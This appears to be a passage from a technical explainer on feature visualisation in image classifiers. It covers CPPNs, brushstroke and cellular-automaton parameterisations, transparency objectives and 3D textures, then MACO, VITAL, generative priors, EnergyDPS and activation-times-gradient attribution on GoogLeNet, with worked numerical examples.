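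CPPNs have a scientific use in neuroscience. In *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) used CPPNs to look for a continuous family of images to which a neuron responds equally, and published their code as cppn_for_invariances. They tested the method on artificial neurons and on a network fitted to recordings from a macaque's primary visual cortex. It found the directions in which an image could change without changing the response, which a single optimised image cannot show. In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) extended the work to compare neurons, which is difficult when the neurons prefer different positions, sizes and orientations.

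Other researchers study the CPPN itself. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* points out that a CPPN's image is a complete record of its output, because every possible input is a point in the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) also displays each hidden node as an image, colouring every point by the node's activation there. Researchers can inspect an entire CPPN this way without optimisation, but a classifier has far too many possible inputs to show in one picture.

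### Brushstrokes and cellular automata

An image can also be constrained to consist of brushstrokes. *Neural Painters* (Nakano, 2019) trained a network to imitate the strokes of MyPaint, a painting program that does not provide gradients. Twelve numbers describe each stroke: two for pressure, one for brush size, three for colour and six for the three points that set its path. Gradients through the network let the optimiser adjust these numbers to raise the score of an ImageNet class, which produces paintings of pandas, violins and starfish.

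Nakano found that optimising for several classifiers at once improved the results by reducing the effect of each one's flaws. That is useful for art, but researchers can learn less from the picture about any one classifier, whose flaws may be what they want to find. Nakano also painted photographs by matching only their content in a classifier's activations. He used no style image, so the style came from the strokes alone. The same photograph looks quite different in grey strokes, even with the same classifier.

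The work also shows a limit to the general rule. An early version included a setting that lifted the brush off the canvas. A painting agent trained through this version soon produced only invisible strokes. Small changes to its settings left the strokes invisible, so the gradient was no longer useful even though the process was differentiable. Nakano removed the brush-lifting setting.

*Self-Organising Textures* (2021) uses the rule of a neural cellular automaton as its parameters. The automaton is a grid of cells that all use the same small network to update themselves repeatedly from their neighbours. The program runs it for 32 to 64 steps, compares the Gram matrices of its image with those of a sample texture, and adjusts the rule. The trained automaton keeps moving, but successive images stay aligned without the extra measures that the 2018 frames required. The researchers suggest that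 the small, local updates and the random number of steps before each comparison encourage this alignment.

For the artwork *Hexells*, Mordvintsev trained some automata with a feature-visualisation objective instead of a sample texture. Its moving patterns reflect both the automaton's rule and the classifier. *Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) continues the work in graphics, where these systems' ability to repair damaged patterns is useful in itself.

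### Transparent images

The picture of a single neuron normally does not distinguish the areas that matter greatly to the neuron from those that barely matter. One solution is to give every pixel an opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that the optimiser can leave unimportant areas transparent. A classifier accepts only ordinary colours, so the program first blends the image with a background:

$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{image} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{background}.$$

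The background has to change at every step, because against a fixed black background a transparent pixel would just be a way of painting black. When each step uses a new random background, a pixel can become transparent without lowering the neuron's activation much only if the neuron responds about equally well to whatever appears there. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues tried real photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds, and found that the choice made no meaningful difference as long as the backgrounds varied enough.

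Left alone, the optimiser makes everything opaque, because this gives it full control over what the neuron receives. The researchers therefore multiplied the original objective $f$ by the average transparency:

$$f_{\text{new}} = f \cdot \big(1 - \text{mean}(\alpha)\big).$$

Let $m$ be the mean opacity and $N$ the number of pixels. The derivative with respect to the opacity of pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}}{\partial \alpha_p} = (1-m)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_p} - \frac{f}{N}.$$

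When $f$ is positive, the pixel becomes more opaque only if

$$\frac{1}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_p} > \frac{1}{N(1-m)}.$$

In an image of 100 pixels with a mean opacity of 0.2, making a pixel more opaque must therefore raise the activation at a relative rate of more than 1.25% per unit of opacity to improve the objective. At a mean opacity of 0.9, the threshold is 10%. The objective balances itself because this threshold rises as the image fills up. Pixels outside the neuron's receptive field have no effect on $f$, so they always fade. If $f$ is negative, however, the multiplication rewards opacity, so the method only works when the activation is positive.

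The opaque areas show which parts of the picture the neuron's activation depends on under this trade-off, but $\alpha$ does not measure importance on a fixed scale. The method is less informative for a channel, because a channel's total activation grows roughly in proportion to the fraction $m$ of the image that its pattern covers. The new objective is therefore roughly proportional to $m(1-m)$, which is highest when half the image is opaque. The other half is transparent because of this formula, even though copies of the pattern there would activate the channel just as well.

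Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, tested both ideas on a different task, generating 3D objects from captions. They measured how often a separate model matched a picture of the object to the right caption. Rewarding transparency without random backgrounds did not improve accuracy, which was 25.8% before they added the reward and 23.7% after. With random backgrounds as well, accuracy rose to 44.1%.

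In another comparison, with random backgrounds throughout, they tested the multiplication itself on 153 captions. Accuracy was 35.3% with no reward for transparency and 34.6% with the 2018 formula, a difference of one object. Capping the reward at an average transparency of 88% raised accuracy to 62.1%. Adding the capped reward to the objective instead of multiplying gave the same accuracy, and they found this version more stable. A cap is worth trying when visualising neurons this way, although nobody seems to have tested one on neurons.

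Recent feature visualisation methods still use transparency but no longer optimise the opacity. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a method that sums the gradient's magnitude at each pixel over the whole optimisation and shows only the areas with large totals. *VITAL* (2025) uses a similar method to hide areas that have remained noise. This requires no additional objective and leaves the picture itself unchanged. But it shows only where the objective was most sensitive to changes, whereas the random backgrounds test whether other content would work equally well.

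### Textures on 3D objects

Computer graphics usually represents a 3D object as a mesh of triangles, with its colours stored in a flat image called a texture. A UV map assigns each corner of a triangle to a point in the texture. To lay the surface out flat, the map cuts it into patches.

The simplest way to cover an object with a neural pattern is to optimise the flat texture as an ordinary image and then wrap it around the object. This leaves visible seams. Points on either side of a cut are adjacent on the object but may be far apart in the texture, so nothing makes their colours match. The texture's patches also have different orientations and scales, so stripes change direction and width across the object.

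*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* avoids this by optimising what a viewer would see:

1. Start with a random texture in the Fourier parameterisation.
2. Point a camera at the centre of the object from a random direction and render a picture.
3. Run the picture through the classifier and compute the gradient of the objective for each pixel.
4. Use the surface map to find where in the texture each pixel came from, and pass the gradient there.
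5. Update the texture and return to step 2.

In the rendered picture, the two sides of a cut lie next to each other, so the classifier's filters cover both and the gradient adjusts them together. The shape never changes, and the texture can have any resolution.

Style transfer works the same way, with the original texture supplying the content. At first, every view received all elements of the style, so a texture based on Van Gogh's *Starry Night* had stars from every angle. The researchers improved the results by comparing the style with a running average of Gram matrices over recent views. They could process textures of more than 10 million pixels on one consumer graphics card. They also had one decorated rabbit printed in coloured sandstone.

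These textures are mainly artistic. Rendering from random angles does extend transformation robustness to three dimensions, because a pattern must activate the unit even when the surface turns away from the camera. But the result also depends on the rabbit's shape, which someone chose for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

The largest influence has been on graphics. Jain and colleagues describe the 2018 article as the closest earlier work to their own and note that it optimised only texture. Their method also optimises shape, using a neural radiance field, a network that maps each point in space to a density and a colour. This network resembles a CPPN with a third coordinate. Varying the camera mattered here too, because a narrow range of angles tended to produce flat, billboard-like objects.

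*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) kept the random cameras but took the gradient from a diffusion model. The program adds noise to a rendered view and has the model predict that noise, with a caption as a guide. It uses the prediction error to work out how to change the view, then backpropagates that change through the renderer to the 3D scene. The paper calls the scene a "differentiable image parameterization", and *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) still uses the term for scenes made of soft coloured blobs.

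Text-to-3D generation can also repeat features across views, much like the stars that appear in every view. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) uses a generated corgi to illustrate the Janus problem, in which an object repeats its front, such as a face, on several sides. The diffusion model scores each view without information about the camera's position, so it may push every view towards a typical picture of a corgi.

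Renderers are useful for interpretability mainly because they let a researcher change one property of a scene at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues suggested in their survey. In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that predicts the responses of neurons in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex. They deformed a flat sheet or a sphere to raise a neuron's predicted response, with penalties to keep the surface smooth. They kept the camera and light fixed and gave the object no texture.

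They then kept one optimised object and varied its pose and lighting separately. The neuron still responded when the object was rotated moderately, but it responded strongly only when the light came from near the front and the upper right. The object's curve remained visible under almost all lighting directions, so the neuron evidently responded to a particular pattern of shading as well as to the curve. A flat optimised picture could not have separated the effect of the shading from that of the curve.

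The shapes activated the model neurons less than pictures optimised without a 3D constraint did, and the researchers attribute this to the shapes' lack of texture. They also selected neurons whose earlier pictures looked like shapes, and tested pose and lighting on only one of them. The method has not yet been shown to work for neurons chosen at random or for the channels of an ordinary image classifier.

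## Using stronger priors on deeper networks

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed their recipe on GoogLeNet. The same recipe often gives pictures full of fine, repetitive texture on deeper residual networks such as ResNet50 and on vision transformers. Later methods use stronger priors, which fix some property of natural images in advance, compare the picture with real photographs, or produce it with a generative model.

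### Where the 2017 recipe fails

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 or 32 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then let every patch use information from every other patch. The gradient of a transformer unit can therefore cover the whole image even in the first layers, unlike that of a mid-level GoogLeNet neuron. This lets the optimiser raise the unit's activation by changing pixels almost anywhere.

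Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, examined the frequencies in the pictures to look for the problem. Using the 2017 parameterisation, they made ten pictures for each of a ViT's 1,000 classes and averaged the strength of each frequency across them. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs did. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They suggest that scaling the Fourier coefficients no longer works in very deep networks, where high frequencies eventually appear anyway. This is plausible, because the scaling slows the growth of high frequencies but does not limit their final strength.

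Random transformations help less on deeper networks than they did on GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that the recipe fails on modern architectures however many are used. They include the method from *What do vision transformers learn?* (Ghiasi and colleagues, 2022) among those that rely on such transformations. They consider these methods faithful to the network but say they still fail on large modern classifiers.

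### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

The alternative that Fel and colleagues propose is magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. The 2017 recipe lets the optimiser change both the strength, or magnitude, of each wave and its phase, the position of its crests. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average values in photographs and leaves only the phases free:

1. Compute the average magnitude $r$ of each wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This needs doing only once.
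2. Give every wave a starting phase $\varphi$.
3. Build the image $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$, where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform.
4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, cut out a random crop covering about a quarter of the image, and resize it.
5. Run the crop through the network and backpropagate the objective to the phases.
6. Update the phases and return to step 3, for 256 steps in all.

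The researchers chose phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. A small example shows how much it can change. Add a wave of strength 1 to a wave of strength ⅓ that repeats three times as often, and follow the sum over the first quarter of the longer wave:

| Position along the longer wave | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both waves start by rising | 0 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
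| Short wave turned upside down | 0 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

Both sums contain the same waves at the same strengths, but the first rises steeply and then stays fairly level, like an edge, while the second climbs gradually to a peak.

The sum of an image's squared pixel values depends only on its Fourier magnitudes. MACO fixes these magnitudes, so all its images have the same overall contrast before clipping or cropping. The optimiser cannot raise the activation by adding contrast or by strengthening the fine waves that make up speckle. MACO also has no penalty weight to tune.

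To test the method, Fel and colleagues made 500 class pictures with each approach, using a ViT, FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts several patch sizes) and ResNetV2. They measured how far each picture lay from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole collection of pictures with a collection of photographs, and counted how often six other classifiers gave the pictures the intended label. Each cell below gives the result for the 2017 parameterisation and then for MACO:

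| Network | Distance from real photographs | FID | Recognised by other classifiers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 → 1,473 | 250 → 231 | 40% → 81% |
| ViT | 1,817 → 1,097 | 258 → 242 | 40% → 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 → 1,248 | 318 → 313 | 38% → 91% |

The first two measures give better scores to images that resemble photographs, which favours MACO because it starts with a photographic spectrum. The third is more informative, because a pattern that merely exploits a weakness of one network should often fail on others.

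In a further study, 174 participants each saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part in each, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. People who saw pictures from the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better than people who saw no pictures. MACO pictures raised the odds of a correct choice about 2.5-fold over no pictures and 1.9-fold over the 2017 pictures. A mask that hid unimportant areas did not improve the results, and the ViT was harder to predict than either of the two convolutional networks. Every unit in the study was a class, such as "broccoli" or "Nile crocodile", so a participant who recognised the object could look for the copy that left it visible. The study therefore supports MACO for class pictures but provides little evidence about units inside a network.

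A more natural picture also activates the unit less. On FlexiViT, removing the random crops and noise raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but also increased the distance from real photographs from 618 to 707. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, including spurious cues. For example, a detector for regular stripes would favour an image with most of its energy at one frequency, but MACO spreads the energy across frequencies as an average photograph does.

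MACO's magnitude constraint can be unnecessary on a network where the 2017 recipe works well. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and strengthens whatever a unit responds to in it. On InceptionV1, MACO with the magnitudes fixed at the photograph's own values gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast than the Fourier parameterisation did. The paper therefore uses the Fourier version for that network and describes MACO as better suited to deeper ones.

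### The unit matters as well as the prior

A better prior does not help much if the unit is a poor choice. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO on both raw units and SAE features. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the six units that contributed most to the classifier's prediction and made a picture that maximised their summed activations. They then checked whether the classifier gave the picture the same label as the photograph:

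| Network | Raw units | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8, a small transformer trained without labels | 8% | 89% |

Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the low scores for raw transformer units to entangled features, but part of the gap may come from the sign of the activations. A unit can support a class through a negative activation, and their formula then counts it as an important contributor. The objective still pushes its activation upwards, which works against the class. Transformer features are often negative, whereas the final features of a ResNet never are, because they come after a rectifier. Reversing the objective for such units would show how much of the gap remains.

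### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO still maximises an activation. *VITAL* instead optimises an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are crops of training photographs that strongly activate the unit.

Suppose that a channel has activations of 0.2, 3, 1 and 5 at four positions in the current picture, and 0, 4, 0 and 1 in a reference. The program sorts both lists and pairs the smallest values with each other, then the next smallest, and so on. The reference values become targets:

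| Current activation | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The loss is the average squared difference, here (0.04 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 1.5. If there are several references, the program first averages their sorted lists. It adds up the losses over the channels of a few chosen layers, and the optimiser changes the image to reduce the total. Small penalties on large pixel values and total variation remove some of the remaining noise.

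This discourages repetition because, if the reference photographs each contain one dog's face, a picture with a face in every corner has too many high activations. But sorting discards positions and treats each channel separately, which may contribute to the method's trouble with complex spatial arrangements. The researchers acknowledge this weakness in VITAL and in the methods they compared it with.

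Matching activations alone would also reproduce backgrounds. If the crops for a bird's-beak unit often contain grass, the grass detectors will be active in the references. For internal units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before matching, so a grass detector that contributes nothing to the beak unit has little influence on the picture. VITAL computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's activation backwards and divides it among the activations that produced it.

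The researchers tested class pictures from five networks. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage that the visualised network assigned to the intended class. The second is the percentage that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, assigned to it:

| Network | 2017 recipe | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs (CLIP only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21 / 7 | 29 / 13 | 100 / 67 | 69 |
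| DenseNet121 | 16 / 5 | 9 / 9 | 100 / 59 | 71 |
| ConvNeXt | 60 / 3 | 66 / 7 | 100 / 64 | 66 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 100 / 68 | 65 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17 / 10 | 25 / 18 | 90 / 56 | 66 |

Pictures from DeepInversion, an earlier method that combines activation statistics with a class objective, also scored 100% with ResNet50 itself, but CLIP recognised only 30% of them. The method does not work with ViTs.

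MACO's results here are surprisingly poor compared with those in its own evaluation. There, each of six other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the MACO pictures made from ResNetV2, while here ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO pictures made from ResNet50 itself. The two evaluations used different networks and different image sizes (512 pixels there, 224 here). A gap this large suggests that settings matter a great deal, and that readers should be cautious about the results researchers report for a competitor's method.

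In a study with 58 participants, VITAL also scored best when people rated how well a picture matched a class name or a set of photographs. In a harder task, participants described a picture in their own words. VITAL's median score for how close these descriptions came to the class name was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. VITAL took about 40 seconds to produce a class picture, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and it took two to three minutes to produce a picture of an internal unit.

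VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but they are weaker evidence about what causes a high score, because they are closer to a summary of dataset examples than to the result of an independent search. If most reference photographs of dumbbells include an arm, the method may draw one whether or not arms raise the dumbbell score. Relevance weighting can reduce this problem, but the picture then depends on the attribution being correct.

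### Generative models and the standing objection

A generative model provides a stronger prior still, because it has learned to generate whole images. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this approach in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. Their method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. The optimiser adjusts the code to maximise $a(G(z))$ and leaves the generator unchanged.

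As with the Fourier parameterisation, a small step changes the image by $\epsilon JJ^\top g$, where $g$ is the pixel gradient and $J$ now contains the derivatives of the generator. This $J$ restricts the image far more than the Fourier one does. If a code of 4,000 numbers produces an image of 150,528 values, the optimiser can move in at most 4,000 independent directions from any point, and it cannot add speckle that the generator is unable to produce.

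The standing objection is that nobody can tell from such a picture what came from the unit and what came from the generator. Suppose that we describe images by their amounts of fur and grass, and that a generator with a single latent number always raises both together. Then $J = (1,1)^\top$. A unit that responds only to fur has the gradient $g = (1,0)^\top$, but

$$JJ^\top g = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

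The grass grows as fast as the fur, even though the unit does not respond to grass. A generator can also leave out a cue that it never learned to produce. Fel and colleagues and *VITAL* avoid generative priors for this reason.

Newer methods use diffusion models that generate images from text. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares them in the most detail and proposes a rival method. According to that paper, DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of the words in a prompt with lists of numbers, then adjusts those numbers to raise the unit's expected activation over the generated images. DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words instead.

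Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts work well for classes, which already have names, but poorly for internal units. A unit that detects an unusual texture may have no adequate description. For one SAE feature, the best picture they obtained with DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is a single example from a competitor's experiments, but it illustrates that a search over words can miss images that activate a unit much more strongly.

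Another of their experiments shows why a high activation does not answer the standing objection. They guided a diffusion model towards one SAE feature and a caption about a great white shark at the same time. All four pictures activated the feature strongly, at between 16 and 18, but their content changed completely as the score for matching the caption rose from 4 to 41. Something other than the feature therefore determined much of what the pictures showed.

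Researchers can investigate a doubtful part of a picture by erasing it and measuring the activation again, or by repeating the visualisation with a different generative model. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 face images. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. This confirms that the prior affects the pictures, but quality scores don't show which objects it added.

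### A single mode or a range of samples

Zhou and colleagues also offer a general account of what these methods do. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image among natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a unit. Regularised optimisation maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is the penalty. The image with the highest value is also the peak, or mode, of the distribution

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

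The regulariser therefore acts as a prior, with $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ in place of $p(x)$. It can be a poor substitute, since with total variation as the penalty, the most probable images are those with a single uniform colour.

Even a perfect prior would leave a second problem, because the mode of a distribution can be very unlike its typical members. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet nearly every actual sequence contains both heads and tails. Images have many thousands of dimensions, so the most probable image can be similarly unrepresentative.

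The alternative is to draw many samples from a distribution that favours high activations:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. This formula follows from a trade-off. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, we want the one closest to natural images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$. Adding a multiplier $\beta$ for the activation and a multiplier $\mu$ to keep the total probability at 1, and setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero, gives

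$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + 1 - \beta s(x) + \mu = 0,$$

and solving for $q(x)$ gives the formula above.

Take three types of image with natural probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, their weights are $0.90$, $0.09e \approx 0.245$ and $0.01e^3 \approx 0.201$. Dividing by the total of 1.345 gives 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15:

| $\beta$ | Type 1 (activation 0) | Type 2 (activation 1) | Type 3 (activation 3) | Average activation |
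|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 2.99 |

Maximising the activation shows only the third type. Even if $p(x)$ were known exactly, the mode of $q(x)$ would show the first type at $\beta = 1$ and the third at $\beta = 2$. No value of $\beta$ would make the second type the mode, although the unit responds to it.

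In the same example, sampling gives a different distribution from keeping every dataset image above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the second and third types in proportions of 0.90 and 0.10, with an average activation of 1.2. Most of the images it keeps are only just above the threshold. At $\beta = \log 4$, the sampling distribution also has an average activation of 1.2, with proportions of 0.47, 0.19 and 0.34 for the three types. Its KL divergence from natural images is 1.02, compared with 2.30 for the threshold.

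The drawback of that closeness is that 47% of these samples do not activate the unit at all. Someone who looked at only a few might conclude that the unit responds to the most common kind of photograph. To avoid this mistake, one has to compare the samples with unguided ones or show each sample's activation.

### EnergyDPS and its test on DINOv3

Sampling from this distribution requires a model of natural images. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model that takes no text prompt, and call their sampler EnergyDPS, for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling. It works as follows:

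1. Start with random noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ that lies behind the current noisy image $x_i$.
3. Take the diffusion model's usual step towards a less noisy image.
4. Run $\hat{x}_0$ through the network under study and compute the unit's activation.
5. Backpropagate to the noisy image and add $\zeta_i \beta \nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$ to the result of step 3, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.
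6. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.

The procedure needs no training for each new unit, but it only approximates the formula. Early in sampling, many clean images could underlie the same noisy one. An exact sampler would account for all of them, but EnergyDPS uses a single estimate. Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version samples correctly and describe their own as a practical substitute. Their code also turns off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap.

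They tested it on 100 SAE features from a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. They adjusted each method to reach activations similar to those of the four strongest ImageNet photographs. Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them. The raters described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4:

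| Method | Activation | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Human raters scored EnergyDPS about a point higher than either alternative. Descriptions from the raters and AI models, taken together, also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. However, individual scores vary widely. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The simple averages of the four people's scores are 2.02 and 1.79 for the alternatives and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which do not quite match the published summary.

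The work is a preprint in which the researchers test their own method, and four human raters are too few to settle the comparison. It is also unclear whether the baseline was really MACO. An appendix expands the acronym as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly, whereas MACO optimises phases. If the program adjusted pixels, EnergyDPS was compared with a weaker method. Raters did not score dataset examples, so the test does not show that EnergyDPS is better than looking at photographs. The test also does not cover transformers.

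The raters also saw only strongly guided samples, so the test provides little evidence about the advantage of sampling at moderate values of $\beta$. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the samples moved from unguided ones as guidance increased. The distance rose from 30 at an average activation of 6 to 65 at an activation of 16, which is close to the level in the test. In a separate example, weaker guidance revealed content that a picture of the maximum would have missed: one feature's samples contained green surfaces and court markings at low activations, and a tennis ball at high ones.

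The choice of unit affected the results, as it did for Yamauchi and colleagues. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS pictures of 100 random neurons an average score of 2.24, and those of 100 random SAE features an average of 2.90. But even a well-chosen feature may respond to something that does not look natural, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can hide such cues.

Generating one EnergyDPS image took 96 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most strongly activate a single feature took 4,252 seconds. The search takes less time per feature when many features are studied, because a single pass through the photographs can record all their activations.

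### Which prior to use

| Purpose | Suitable prior | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Find what raises a unit's activation in GoogLeNet or a similar network | 2017 Fourier parameterisation with random transformations | Fine texture may need a long run |
| Do the same in a deeper network without a learned image model | MACO, preferably on SAE features if the network is a transformer | The fixed spectrum may exclude the unit's preferred pattern |
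| Look for an unnatural cue or a flaw in the network | The weakest prior that gives a readable picture | Some patterns may be artefacts of the optimisation |
| Show a recognisable example of a class | VITAL | Reference photographs may supply the background |
| Explore a class that words describe well | Prompt optimisation with a diffusion model | The prompt and the image model both add content |
| See the range of natural images that activate a unit | EnergyDPS at several values of $\beta$ | Weakly guided samples may not activate the unit |

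An important conclusion about a unit is worth checking with pictures made using both a weak and a strong prior. A pattern that appears in both is less likely to come from the strong prior. If a pattern appears only with the strong prior, erasing it from the picture and measuring the activation again can show whether the unit responds to it.

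## Explaining one image with visualisations, attribution and neuron groups

A feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to in general. To explain one decision, we also need to know which units were active on the image and how much each affected the result. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a photograph of a Labrador puppy beside a kitten as an example. It examines hidden layers such as mixed4d to explain GoogLeNet's scores for the classes "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

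### The semantic dictionary

At any one position of mixed4d, the network describes the photograph with 528 activations. A reader can do little with such a list. The researchers' blog post, also called *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, gives the example of learning that neuron 538 fired a little, which isn't very helpful even to an expert. A semantic dictionary replaces the channel numbers with pictures:

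1. Make a feature visualisation of every channel in the layer. This takes a few hours on a graphics card, but the same pictures serve for every photograph.
2. Run the photograph through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Choose a position, such as one on the puppy's ear.
4. Pair each activation at that position with the picture of its channel.
5. Sort the pairs by activation and display the strongest few.

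The viewer then sees pictures that resemble a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur, in order of strength.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" argues that writing "floppy ear" under the number instead would lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. One label would merge them. Other patterns are familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn patterns for which people have no concept.

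Feature visualisations depend on the parameterisation and the prior, may miss part of what a polysemantic unit responds to, and leave the viewer to guess which parts of the picture matter. Sorting channels by raw activation can also mislead, because an activation that is ordinary for one channel may be extreme for another. The dictionary works with any set of directions, so SAE features could replace channels.

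### Activation grids

While a semantic dictionary covers one position at a time, an activation grid covers the whole photograph, with one picture for each of the 196 positions in mixed4d. Let $v$ be the list of 528 activations that the photograph produces at one position. The optimiser starts a new small image and maximises its activation in the direction $v$, so the picture combines the channels in proportion to how strongly the photograph activated them. If three channels have activations of 5, 4 and 1, raising the first adds five times as much to the objective as raising the third by the same amount, so weak detections barely show.

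Doubling every number in $v$ doubles the objective but leaves its peaks in the same places, so a faint detection and a strong one can produce the same picture. To show the difference in strength, the researchers scaled the area of each picture by the magnitude of $v$, so positions where the network detected little get small tiles.

Separate optimisation also makes the grid incoherent. Some dog snouts face left and others right, for no reason to do with the photograph. The published code, *Activation Grids*, reduces this by sharing parameters, as in the aligned frames. It first sorts the activations into six groups, using the factorisation described below, and gives each group its own set of image parameters $G_j$. The parameters for the picture at position $i$ are then

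$$0.7\,U_i + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{6} g_{ij}\,G_j,$$

where $U_i$ belongs to that position alone and $g_{ij}$ is the strength of group $j$ there, scaled so that each group's largest strength is 1. Positions with similar activations then tend to get similar pictures, so a match in detail between neighbouring tiles may come partly from the shared parameters.

Grids from successive layers show how detections progress from edges to object parts in a single photograph, but they do not show whether a detection affected the "Labrador retriever" score.

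### Activation times gradient

Attribution estimates how much each part of the input or network contributes to the output. The usual saliency map scores each pixel, but a pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and its value changes with brightness and contrast. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" instead applies attribution to hidden layers, where a unit may represent something like a floppy ear.

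They used a simple formula. The attribution of a neuron to class $k$ is its activation times the rate at which the class logit rises with that activation:

$$\text{attribution}_{h,w,c\to k} = A_{h,w,c}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial A_{h,w,c}}.$$

This treats the rest of the network as linear. If the logit kept changing at its current rate as the activation fell to zero, the logit would fall by this amount.

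The numbers below are invented. They describe two channels at one position, near the border between the puppy's ear and the kitten's face:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Attribution, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Whiskers | 4 | −0.25 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | | 0.8 |

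The floppy-ear channel raises the Labrador logit by an estimated 3.0 and lowers the tiger cat logit by 1.2, so it favours the Labrador by 4.2. The whiskers channel favours the cat by 3.0, so together the two channels favour the Labrador by 1.2.

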